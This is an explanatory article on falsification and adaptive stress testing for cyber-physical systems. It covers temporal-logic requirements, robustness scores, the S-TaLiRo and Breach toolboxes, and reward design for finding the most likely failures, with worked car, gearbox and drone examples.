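# Falsification and adaptive stress testing: searching simulations for interaction failures

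## What is falsification, and how does it differ from proving a system safe?

Falsification is a method for finding failures in software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and insulin pumps. An engineer states a requirement ("the car never hits a pedestrian"), simulates the machine and its surroundings, and runs an algorithm that varies events in those surroundings until the machine breaks the requirement or the computing budget runs out. Adaptive stress testing, a related method, looks for the most probable way to fail, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Engineers use both methods mainly when they can't prove mathematically that a system is safe, because the software is too complex or its surroundings are too varied to describe completely.

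The tools are fairly new. Alexandre Donzé published Breach in 2010, Yashwanth Annapureddy and colleagues published S-TaLiRo in 2011, and Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to an airborne collision avoidance system in 2015.

### The closed loop

These machines work in a loop. Sensors feed a controller, the controller acts on the physical world, and the world's response changes what the sensors measure next. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate this loop with three models. The plant model covers the physical parts, such as an engine or a vehicle body. The controller model covers the software. The environment model covers outside influences, such as turbulence, other drivers or a diabetic patient's meals. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front,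 the environment model is little more than the lead car's acceleration over time.

Safety is a property of the whole loop formed by a system and its environment. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a requirement not to hit pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as much as the vehicle. Engineers therefore have to examine the two together.

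The system under test is the controller, vehicle or software in which engineers are looking for failures. The search treats it as a black box, running it and recording what happens without using any knowledge of its internals. A disturbance is anything in the simulated environment that the search can choose, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's acceleration. Often there is also a disturbance model, a probability distribution over disturbances that engineers write from expert knowledge or fit to data.

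Failures usually result from a series of events, so the search chooses a whole sequence of disturbances, *x*, with one entry for each time step. Everything else in the simulator stays fixed, so *x* determines the run, *s*, which Corso and colleagues write as *s* = *f*(*x*). Even ten possible disturbances at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences.

The requirement, ψ, is a condition on the run. For two aircraft, it might be that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. This is a safety property, which states that some bad event never happens, so one recorded run in which the event happens refutes it. A liveness property states that some good event eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the event might still happen later. Falsification therefore deals with safety properties and with deadlines ("the car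 reaches its goal within 100 seconds"), which a finite run can violate.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that all use this set-up.

Falsification, in the strict sense, looks for any sequence *x* whose run *f*(*x*) violates ψ. Such a run is called a counterexample, and it need not be plausible. For example, a search that can choose pedestrians' movements freely can return a counterexample in which a pedestrian sprints out from behind a parked van at the last possible moment.

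Most-likely-failure analysis uses the disturbance model to look for the most probable failing sequence. This is the task of adaptive stress testing, which exists largely because engineers find it hard to act on a freak event that no design could survive.

Failure-probability estimation measures how often the system would fail if disturbances followed the disturbance model. Regulators care most about this number because many systems cannot be designed to avoid failure altogether. Estimating it also takes a lot of computation. If one run in a million fails, plain sampling needs many millions of runs to measure the rate.

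Answering one of these questions helps less with the others than one might expect. A system can fail fairly often even if its most likely failure is extremely improbable, because a very large number of different improbable sequences can all end in failure. A counterexample alone does not show how often the system fails.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Verification, in Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's definition, means proving that every combination of permitted starting state and input leads to a run that meets the requirement. Falsification means finding a counterexample, a permitted starting state and input that lead to a run that violates it. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016) note in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* that a system is verifiably correct exactly when no counterexample exists. A model checker, a proof tool that works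 through the possible behaviours of a piece of software, returns either a certificate of correctness or a counterexample.

On large systems, the tools often produce neither a proof nor a counterexample. A proof attempt can stall on a safe system, and a search can find no failures in an unsafe one. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call both outcomes inconclusive.

A counterexample proves that the simulated system violates the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe. Anyone can replay the failing run, and engineers can use it for debugging. Whether the physical machine would fail in the same way depends on how accurate the simulator is.

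A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that the system is safe. Perhaps no failure exists, but the budget may have run out first, or the failure may need a kind of disturbance that the engineers never let the search vary. More runs help only if the budget was the problem. Even then, speeds, distances and times vary continuously, so any finite number of runs leaves the system "almost everywhere, untested", as Kapinski and colleagues put it in mathematical terms. Statistics can turn a search without failures into a bound on the failure rate, but only with further assumptions about how the search sampled its runs. The Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field still listed as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

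Unlike falsification, a completed proof covers infinitely many cases at once, but only within its model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, illustrate this with a water tank. A controller sets the flow in or out at intervals of at most ε seconds, and never chooses an inflow so large that the tank could overflow before the next decision. They prove that the water then stays between empty and full, for every starting level and every interval up to ε. But their equation leaves out disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow, and the theorem applies to a real tank only if the tank fits the model. Their remedy is a monitor that compares the running system with the model and triggers a safe fallback when the two differ.

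Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee proved about a model applies to the deployed system only if the assumptions connecting the two hold.

Scale is the main reason engineers don't prove every system safe and keep improving the models used in the proofs. Kapinski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the software of a premium car might run to 100 million lines, and that no mature proof tool could handle detailed industrial models of physical processes such as engine dynamics. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this.

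### Contracts, and a proof that misses a pedestrian

One response to the problem of scale is to prove the parts separately. Engineers write a contract for each component, specifying what it guarantees as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. If one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, the contracts combine into a proof about the whole system without anyone having to analyse it all at once. When a component changes, only its own contract needs checking again. Cimatti and Tonetta, in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, describe compositional reasoning of this kind as the main purpose of such contracts. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, divide an automatic emergency braking system into perception, control and brakes in this way.

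The following example has the same shape, but it is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

A car travels at 15 m/s. A pedestrian stands in its lane 50 m ahead. The car has three components, each with a contract:

- Perception reports any person who has been continuously visible for 0.5 s.
- The planner commands full braking within 0.2 s of a report.
- The brakes, on that command, slow the car by 5 m/s every second.

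The proof adds the distance the car travels before braking to its braking distance. Perception takes 0.5 s and the planner takes 0.2 s, so the car travels 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 m before it brakes. Braking from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² takes another 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m. The total is 33 m, so the car stops with 17 m to spare. The proof also covers every quicker planner and every stronger brake, which no amount of simulation could do.

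Now suppose the road bends, so that oncoming traffic on the inside of the bend passes between the car and the pedestrian. The pedestrian is visible for 0.4 s, hidden for 0.3 s, visible for 0.4 s, and so on. Perception restarts its count at each interruption and never reaches 0.5 s, so its contract doesn't require a report. The planner and brakes also satisfy their contracts, because the planner receives no report and the brakes receive no command. The car reaches the pedestrian after 3.3 s at full speed, although the pedestrian was visible for 2.0 of those seconds.

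A contract has the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", which is true whenever the assumption is false. All three contracts can therefore hold in a run that ends in a collision. The arithmetic was also right, but the first step, from "there is a pedestrian 50 m ahead" to "perception reports after 0.5 s", assumed an unbroken view. A careful prover would have had to state that premise, and the theorem would then be true but would not apply to this road. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime monitoring of such systems, and found that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified.

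A search over the timing of the traffic finds the collision without anyone having thought of the premise. Suppose each run begins with the pedestrian in view, and the search then chooses the length of every glimpse (0.1 to 5 s) and of every interruption (0.1 to 0.5 s). It scores a run by the distance left between the stopped car and the pedestrian; the falsification tools use a more general score, called robustness, for the same purpose. These are four of the runs it might try, with glimpses of 0.4 s and interruptions of 0.3 s before the long view:

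| Short glimpses before a long view | Report at | Braking begins at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | Stops 17 m short |
| One | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | Stops 6.5 m short |
| Two | 1.9 s | 2.1 s | Hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s |
| Only short glimpses | Never | Never | Hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s |

The score guides the search only once it starts to fall. If the first glimpse lasts half a second or more, the score is always 17 m, so the search has to draw at random. With all lengths equally likely, about one first glimpse in twelve is short enough to lower the score. When the search finds one, it keeps that glimpse and varies what follows, and it typically reaches a collision within a few dozen runs.

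Purely random draws do worse. The car can hit the pedestrian only if the first two glimpses are both shorter than 0.5 s, which happens in fewer than one run in 150. A hundred random runs would more often than not find no collision, and an engineer would be wrong to take that as evidence of safety. A search that varied only the pedestrian's clothing and the car's sensor noise might never find the collision, however many runs it made.

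The counterexample also suggests a repair. If perception added the glimpses together instead of starting over with each one, it would have its half second of viewing after 0.8 s, and the car would stop 12.5 m short.

A collision of this kind is an interaction failure, a system-level violation caused by how components or agents act on one another, though each may meet its own specification. Testing the perception, planner and brakes separately would not expose it, because each meets its specification. Safety engineers knew of such failures long before automated driving. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases a hazard analysis method on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components "none of which may have failed", and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that such losses are growing in number and importance.

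Real cases are seldom as simple as the invented example, in which perception made no mistakes. When an automated test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driving system had detected her 5.6 s before impact and tracked her from then on, according to the US accident investigators at the NTSB. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what the braking system's specifications allowed it to respond to. Because of those limits, the late prediction led to no braking at all, an interaction that is visible only when the two components are examined together.

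## How do S-TaLiRo and Breach turn a requirement into a search?

A search needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure. For the car and the pedestrian, the distance left between them was enough, but someone had to choose that score, and a gearbox or a pacemaker needs a different one. S-TaLiRo and Breach, the two toolboxes behind much of the later work, compute the score from the requirement itself. An engineer writes the requirement in a formal language, the toolbox reduces each simulated run to one number, and a general-purpose optimisation algorithm searches for a run that brings that number below zero.

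### Writing the requirement

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on signals, meaning quantities that change over time, such as speed or altitude. Its smallest formula, an atom, compares some function of the signals with zero, so "speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Larger formulas follow a short grammar, given here in the version of Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*:

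φ := true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here μ is an atom, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U[a,b] means "until", with *a* and *b* in seconds. The other operators are shorthand for combinations of these. "Eventually φ", written F[a,b] φ, stands for true U[a,b] φ. "Always φ", written G[a,b] φ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when it never fails. "Or" and "if … then" are defined using "not" and "and".

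A speed limit for the first 20 seconds is then G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). Operators can nest. One public benchmark, a line of five cars following one another, includes the requirement G[0,70] F[0,30] (gap ≥ 15). This means that from any moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 15 within the next 30 seconds.

### From true or false to a margin

A formula that is merely true or false gives a search nothing to work with. A car that peaks at 60 and a car that peaks at 119 both satisfy the speed limit, and nothing in the word "true" marks the second run as the better place to look. Robustness replaces the truth value with a margin. Writing ρ(φ, *t*) for the robustness of φ at time *t*, the rules are:

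| Formula | Plain reading | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 | The quantity *h* is not negative now | The value of *h* at time *t* |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both hold | The smaller of ρ(φ₁, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *t*) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from *a* to *b* seconds from now | The smallest ρ(φ, *t*′) in that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from *a* to *b* seconds from now | The largest ρ(φ, *t*′) in that window |
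| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ comes true at some moment in that window, and φ₁ holds until then | For each *t*′ in the window, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, *t*′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁) between *t* and *t*′; then take the largest result |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because every part, or every moment, must satisfy the requirement. "Eventually" takes the maximum because one moment is enough. "Or" takes the larger of its two parts, and "if φ₁ then φ₂" takes the larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂), because a run satisfies it either by breaking φ₁ or by meeting φ₂.

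As an example of the "until" rule, suppose a car must stay below a speed limit until it leaves a school zone, and must leave within 10 seconds. At 0, 5 and 10 seconds, its margins below the limit are 12, 4 and 7 km/h, and its distances past the end of the zone are −100, −20 and +30 m. For each possible moment of leaving, the result is the smaller of the distance at that moment and the lowest speed margin so far. This gives −100 at 0 seconds, −20 at 5 seconds and 4 at 10 seconds. The robustness is the largest of these results, 4, which is the car's smallest speed margin before it left the zone.

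A positive value means the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative value means it violates it. A run with a value of zero may do either. For example, a run that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies "at most 120" and violates "below 120", but scores zero on both.

The idea of robustness is older than either toolbox. Fainekos and Pappas defined it for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) gave a similar definition for signal temporal logic, a closely related language, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. In *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) credit Fainekos and Pappas's definition with starting falsification by optimisation, since it gave optimisers a continuous quantity to reduce.

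### The loop, and a car that barely breaks the limit

An input signal, such as the position of a throttle pedal over 50 seconds, has infinitely many values. The tools cut it down to a few. The engineer chooses some control points, which are moments at which the search may set the signal, and a rule for filling in between them, such as holding each value constant or drawing a smooth curve. The loop then runs as follows:

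1. Pick a value for every control point, at random to begin with.
2. Build the full input signals from those values and simulate the system.
3. Compute the robustness of the requirement on the resulting run.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise pass the values and their score to the optimiser, which proposes the next set, and return to step 2.

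The automatic transmission benchmark, a standard test case, simulates a vehicle in Simulink, block-diagram software that many engineers use to design control systems. Its inputs are throttle, from 0 to 100, and brake, from 0 to 325. Its outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The vehicle starts at rest. Requirement AT1 is the speed limit above, G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). By the rules in the table, its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

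Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use AT1 as a running example, with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. A candidate input is therefore ten numbers. One candidate sets the throttle to 100 at the first three points (0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and to 0 afterwards, with no braking. The throttle starts easing off before 20 seconds, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, and the robustness is +0.42. The vehicle passes 120 shortly after 20 seconds, which is outside the period AT1 covers. The other candidate holds the throttle at 100 throughout. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness is −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

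Easing off for the last three seconds of the window changes the peak speed by only about 0.6, but that is enough to turn a failure into a pass. If more throttle always means more speed, which is a fair assumption here, no input can exceed the limit by more than about 0.2, so the counterexamples lie in a small corner of a ten-dimensional box. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that year's round of the yearly tool competition, uniform random sampling found no counterexample in any of ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each.

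The choice of control points also limits what a search can find. With three brake settings in 50 seconds, no candidate can contain a quick double tap on the pedal. Adding points fixes this, but each one adds a dimension to the search, and some dimensions may be useless. In AT1, the last two throttle settings apply at 41.7 and 50 seconds, so they cannot affect the first 20 seconds. The optimiser still varies them like the rest, because it has only ten numbers and a score.

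Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, tried to bring the order of events back into the search. Their version of Breach searches for a good first segment of the input, fixes it, searches for a good second segment, and so on. With five segments and ten possible levels for each, it has 50 options to consider instead of 100,000, but it can miss failures that require the early part of the run to look unpromising. They still found that it could greatly improve performance on some realistic examples, mostly those in which a prefix that gets closer to failure is also a better start.

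### Optimisers on a rough landscape

S-TaLiRo and Breach search for an input whose robustness is below zero, and they must run a simulation to compute the robustness of each input they try.

The minima and maxima used to compute robustness can stop a downhill search before it finds a failure. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor, 1 m from the left wall and 9.5 m from the right, and the search chooses a crosswind that pushes it *u* metres to the right, with *u* between 0 and 10. The requirement is to touch neither wall, so the robustness is the smaller of 1 + *u* and 9.5 − *u*. It climbs from 1 at *u* = 0 to 5.25 at *u* = 4.25, turns sharply, and falls to −0.5 at *u* = 10. A search that starts at *u* = 2 and always goes downhill ends at *u* = 0, a metre from the left wall, and never finds the collision on the right.

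Real requirements nest many such choices over time. Usually a single signal at a single moment determines the whole score, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call that moment the critical time. In both AT1 runs it is 20 seconds. A small change to the input can move the critical time, and the slope of the score then changes abruptly. A gear change, or any other switch inside the simulated system, can also make the score jump. Signals that take only a few values produce plateaus, where the score stays the same as the input changes. One gearbox requirement is that after shifting into first gear, the vehicle stays in first for at least 2.5 seconds. The formula depends on whether the gear is first, so a gearbox that leaves first after 2.6 seconds can score the same as one that stays for 20.

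For these reasons the tools rely on optimisers that need only heights, not slopes. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current input. It keeps every improvement and sometimes a change for the worse, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. In the corridor, this gives it some chance of crossing the ridge. The Nelder-Mead method holds a small set of inputs, eleven for a ten-dimensional problem, and repeatedly replaces the worst by moving it through the middle of the others to the far side. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a normal distribution, moves the distribution towards the best of the batch, and stretches it along directions that have led to improvements. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of every untried input, with an uncertainty, and the algorithm picks an input that looks either promising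 or poorly explored. Fitting the model takes computing time, so this method is worthwhile mainly when each simulation is slow.

Breach offers the first three and does a round of sampling before running the optimiser. With Nelder-Mead, it also tries corners of the box, where every setting is at its lowest or highest. The AT1 counterexample is at such a corner, and random draws almost never land near one. But a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, and the number doubles with each added control point.

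Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) reported in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that searches guided by robustness found violations more consistently than uniform sampling did, though the advantage varies considerably between requirements.

Other researchers have changed the robustness function rather than the optimizer. Corso and colleagues describe smooth approximations to the minimum and maximum. Akazaki and Hasuo added operators that average over a time window, so that robustness depends on more than one moment. When they rewrote requirements with these operators and ran them on a modified S-TaLiRo, some searches finished several times faster, and some succeeded where searches using the original formula had failed.

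### When one signal hides another

Taking the smaller or larger of two margins makes sense only if the margins are comparable, and often they aren't. Requirement AT6a of the gearbox benchmark is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the vehicle stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. By the "if … then" rule, its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak vehicle speed in those 4 seconds.

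Take a run in which the engine peaks at 4,000 and the vehicle at 30. The two numbers are 1,000 and 5, so the score is 1,000. If the vehicle peaks at 34 instead, the run is much closer to the forbidden combination, but the score is still 1,000. Vehicle speed has no effect until the engine speed has come down almost to the threshold. Until then, the optimiser can lower the score only by slowing the engine. The easiest way to do that is to ease off the throttle, which slows the vehicle as well. Researchers call this the scale problem.

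The obvious remedy is to divide each signal by its range, so that all margins run from 0 to 1. Corso and colleagues point out that engineers may not know these ranges in advance for a system they can only run.

ForeSee, a tool built on Breach, avoids the comparison instead. It treats the formula as a tree, with "if … then" at the top of AT6a and the engine and vehicle conditions on separate branches. It selects a path down the tree, computes a numerical margin only for the part at the end of that path, and checks only whether the other parts are true or false. In AT6a, ForeSee can score the vehicle's speed in its own units while checking only whether the engine condition holds. The resulting score is called QB-Robustness, for quantitative and Boolean.

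It isn't known in advance which path will work, so ForeSee also searches over the paths, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. It tries a path, runs CMA-ES on the selected part for a limited number of rounds, and records the lowest score. It then returns more often to paths that produced low scores, but still occasionally tries the less-tried ones. As a result, it uses some simulations on paths that don't work.

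### Two toolboxes and their descendants

S-TaLiRo and Breach share the design described so far. Both are toolboxes for Matlab, the engineering software that includes Simulink. They treat the model as a black box and let the user switch optimisers.

Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues built S-TaLiRo to falsify requirements on arbitrary Simulink models. Breach could already compute robustness and explore a model's parameters, but they noted in *S-TaLiRo* (2011) that it could not yet do this. Breach has since added falsification. Verimag, the French laboratory whose site hosts Breach, lists falsification with various optimisers among the tool's uses, along with checking recorded data against a requirement and testing models from simulators other than Simulink.

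The two tools also compute an atom's margin differently. Breach uses the value of the function in the atom. S-TaLiRo, in its 2011 form, treats the atom as a region in the space of all signals and solves a small convex optimisation problem to find how far the current state is from the region's edge. For AT1 the two margins are the same. But if the requirement is that the gap between two cars stay at or below 40, and the current gap is 30, Breach's margin is 10, while S-TaLiRo's is 10/√2, or about 7.1, using ordinary straight-line distance in a plane whose axes are the two cars' positions. The sign is always the same, so both tools identify the same runs as counterexamples, but they may rank the other runs differently and so search in a different order.

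In the 2011 paper's demonstration, four heaters serve ten rooms, and a controller moves the heaters between rooms and switches them on and off, giving 3,360 combinations of position and switch setting. S-TaLiRo chose the ten starting temperatures, between 17 and 18 degrees, and four control points for an outside input. It found a run in which a room fell below its permitted minimum, with a robustness of −0.429. Its optimisers at the time were a Monte Carlo method, which makes random moves biased towards low robustness, and ant colony optimisation. If time ran out before it found a violation, the tool returned the run with the lowest robustness, which could still show a developer where the design was weakest.

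Later tools reuse these parts. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presented a Python version, usually written Ψ-TaLiRo, in which users can replace the robustness calculator as well as the optimiser. Its team entered the competition with a form of Bayesian optimisation that tries to violate all of a model's requirements at once, dropping each one once it is violated. ARIsTEO builds on S-TaLiRo for models that take hours to simulate. It learns a fast approximation of the model, searches that, and checks any failure on the original. ATheNA, also built on S-TaLiRo, combines robustness with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT1, that score rewards high throttle in the first 17 seconds and low braking in the first 25. This comes close to giving the search the answer, and Khandait and colleagues report that the ATheNA team got its hand-written scores by reverse-engineering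 the models. An engineer who knows the system well might reasonably do the same, but the result then partly reflects the engineer's knowledge.

Many falsification benchmarks are engines and gearboxes because the car industry took up the method early. S-TaLiRo's developers tested it on an industrial-size engine model in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements* (2015). Engineers at Volvo Cars, working with Chalmers University of Technology, adapted Breach to their own practice. Volvo's test engineers write requirements as Simulink diagrams rather than in temporal logic. The diagrams output only 1 or 0, so a search has no margin to reduce. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) translates them automatically into signal temporal logic.

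Translating a diagram into a formula can make the formula needlessly long or its score less useful for the search. If a diagram checks an engine-speed limit every hundredth of a second for 10 seconds, a literal translation has 1,001 parts and more than 31,000 characters, where a single "always" would do. Two translations with the same meaning can also score differently. Suppose the rule is "in third gear or lower, stay below 50; otherwise, stay below 200", and a car is in second gear at a speed of 20. If the rule is written as "low gear and below 50, or high gear and below 200", it scores 1, because the gear is one step inside its limit and the speed is 30 units inside. If it is written as "if low gear then below 50, and if high gear then below 200", it scores 30. When the car accelerates to 40, the first version still scores 1 but the second drops to 10, so only the second guides the search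 toward higher speeds.

Eddeland and colleagues also replaced the minima and maxima with an additive rule, and found that the better version depended on the model and the requirement. These papers show that carmakers study and adapt the tools, which is weaker evidence than a record of defects the tools caught before production.

### What a margin leaves out

Robustness in its usual form measures how far a signal is from a threshold, but not how early or late it gets there. Akazaki and Hasuo give the example of an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond gets the same score as one that opens after 9.99, so the score can't guide a search toward a late airbag. Donzé and Maler had already proposed a measure of time robustness, and the averaging operators combine it with the usual kind.

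A larger omission is that robustness doesn't account for how likely a run is. It depends only on the run, not on the disturbance model. Suppose one strong gust pushes a drone half a metre too far in one run, and in another, twenty independent sensor errors, each with a probability of one in a hundred, together do the same. Both runs score −0.5, although the chance of all twenty errors occurring is one in 10⁴⁰. A plain falsification search stops at whichever run it finds first.

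The search may even favour implausible inputs, because stronger disturbances usually do more damage and the optimiser drifts to the edges of its allowed ranges. The gearbox benchmark permits full throttle and full brake together, a combination few drivers use. Engineers can narrow the ranges or rule out combinations, but the search still treats every input within those limits as equally acceptable and excludes all others.

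Corso and colleagues describe two ways to include probability in the score. In the first, a run that meets the requirement keeps its usual score, and a run that violates it scores −*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of its disturbances. Every failing run then scores below every safe one, and the most likely failure scores lowest. The second uses *c*(*x*) − λ*p*(*x*) for all runs, where *c*(*x*) is the ordinary score, such as robustness, and λ is a positive weight. This can be easier to optimise because likelihood affects the score even before the search finds a failure, but the engineer has to choose λ, which sets how heavily probability counts against the safety margin.

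## How does adaptive stress testing look for the most likely failure?

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. It treats the system's surroundings as an opponent, with a reinforcement learning algorithm choosing the wind, the sensor errors or the movements of other road users at each time step. The algorithm receives a reward if the system fails and a penalty for each improbable event it chooses.

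### The objective

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the problem over a run of *n* steps. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the simulator at step *t*, *x*ₜ the disturbance at that step, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) the probability density that the disturbance model gives to that disturbance in that state. The search has to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ being a failure state.

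Multiplying the densities assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. The model can still make a running pedestrian likely to keep running, because the state includes her speed. A stuck sensor is harder to represent. If the model draws a new error at every step, it gives ten identical errors in a row a very low probability, even though a single fault could cause them all.

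Suppose a drone hits a wall if three successive gusts add up to 3 or more, and each gust follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The density of a sequence of gusts is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of their squares). The squares add up to 3 for the sequence (1, 1, 1) and to 9 for (3, 0, 0). The first sequence is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely, and no failing sequence is more likely. Because the gusts are squared, one large gust lowers the density more than several small ones with the same total, so adaptive stress testing favours small, steady gusts.

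If the first gust had twice the effect of the others, the most likely failure would be (1, 0.5, 0.5). The search makes the gusts strongest where the system is most sensitive, which helps an engineer decide what to fix.

The density of a path is useful only for ranking paths. In the original example, about 4% of random runs fail, but that rate can't be calculated from the density of (1, 1, 1), and most of those failures need not closely resemble that path.

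Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure is also useful as a bound, since no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to the probability of each failing path, not to their combined probability, and it holds only if the search has found the true maximum. They warn that the search can settle on a local maximum, and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

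### From a constraint to a reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn the constrained problem into one:

- Each step before the end earns log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, *R*, of zero or more.
- A run that ends safely loses its miss distance, *d*, a measure of how close it came to failing.

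A run's return is the sum of its rewards. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a logarithm increases with its argument, so a failing path with a higher product of densities than another also has a higher sum of log densities. In the gust example, the sums are −4.26 for (1, 1, 1) and −7.26 for (3, 0, 0). Both paths receive the same bonus, so it doesn't change their order.

A safe path can have a higher return than a failing one if it is much more likely. A failing path returns its log-likelihood plus *R*, and a safe path returns its log-likelihood minus *d*, so the failing path has the higher return only if *R* + *d* is larger than the safe path's advantage in log-likelihood. The most likely failure maximizes the return only if it meets this condition against every safe path.

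A poorly chosen miss distance or bonus can easily make a safe path score higher than a failing one. In the gust example, let the miss distance be half the shortfall, (3 − sum)/2, and let the bonus be zero. The failing path (1, 1, 1) returns −4.26. The safe path (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a miss distance of 0.75, so it returns −3.13 − 0.75 = −3.88, which is higher. An algorithm that maximised the return perfectly would therefore report a safe path. Any bonus above 0.375 fixes the problem.

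Lee and colleagues state the condition loosely, requiring the difference between *R* and −*d* to be "sufficiently large". Their derivation ends by replacing the sum of logs with the product of densities without changing *R* and *d*. This preserves the ranking of failing paths but isn't valid as an equation, because *R* and *d* must be weighed against logs. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer's version gives zero for a failure and a large penalty for a safe run. This is the same reward with a constant subtracted from every finished run, so only the gap between the two outcomes matters.

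The miss distance also guides the search before the algorithm finds its first failure. Until then, every run is safe, and without a miss distance, runs would differ in score only by their likelihood, so the algorithm would learn to do nothing unusual. With the miss distance, a run that passes 10 m from a collision scores better than an equally likely run that passes at 50 m.

When failures happen at different times, changing the unit of measurement can change which one has the higher density. Suppose the drone could also hit the wall after four gusts of 0.75. With standard normal gusts, each extra step lowers the log density by at least 0.92, so the three-gust path is more likely, with a total of −4.26 against −4.80. Recording the same gusts in a unit ten times larger makes their standard deviation 0.1 and raises the density at the mean to about 4. Each extra step can then add up to 1.38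 to the log density, and the four-gust path ranks higher, with 4.41 against 2.65. Dividing each disturbance's density by the density of the expected one would remove this effect, because a step with the expected disturbance would then leave the log density unchanged.

### How the answer differs from the lowest robustness

If the robustness of the drone's requirement is 3 minus the sum of the gusts, and each gust ranges from −3 to 3, the lowest robustness is −6, at (3, 3, 3). That path is about 160,000 times less likely than (1, 1, 1). A falsification tool that stops at the first negative robustness would usually return a path between the two, depending on where its optimiser started.

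Lee and colleagues say their method differs from falsification mainly in its objective. The algorithms overlap, since other researchers have also used reinforcement learning and tree search to minimise robustness. Robustness could even serve as the miss distance, because both fall as a run approaches failure.

The two methods differ once a run has failed. Robustness keeps falling as the violation gets worse, so a search that minimises it moves deeper into the failing region. Adaptive stress testing gives every failure the same bonus and otherwise favours likely runs, so it usually finds failures at the edge of that region, as in (1, 1, 1), where the gusts add up to exactly 3. A car that brushes a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same bonus as one that hits her at full speed, and the gentler collision will often be more likely. An engineer who cares about severity has to include it in the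 definition of failure.

Unlike plain falsification, adaptive stress testing also needs a disturbance model. If the model gives a very low probability to pedestrians changing direction, the search will avoid failures in which they do.

### Tree search over random seeds

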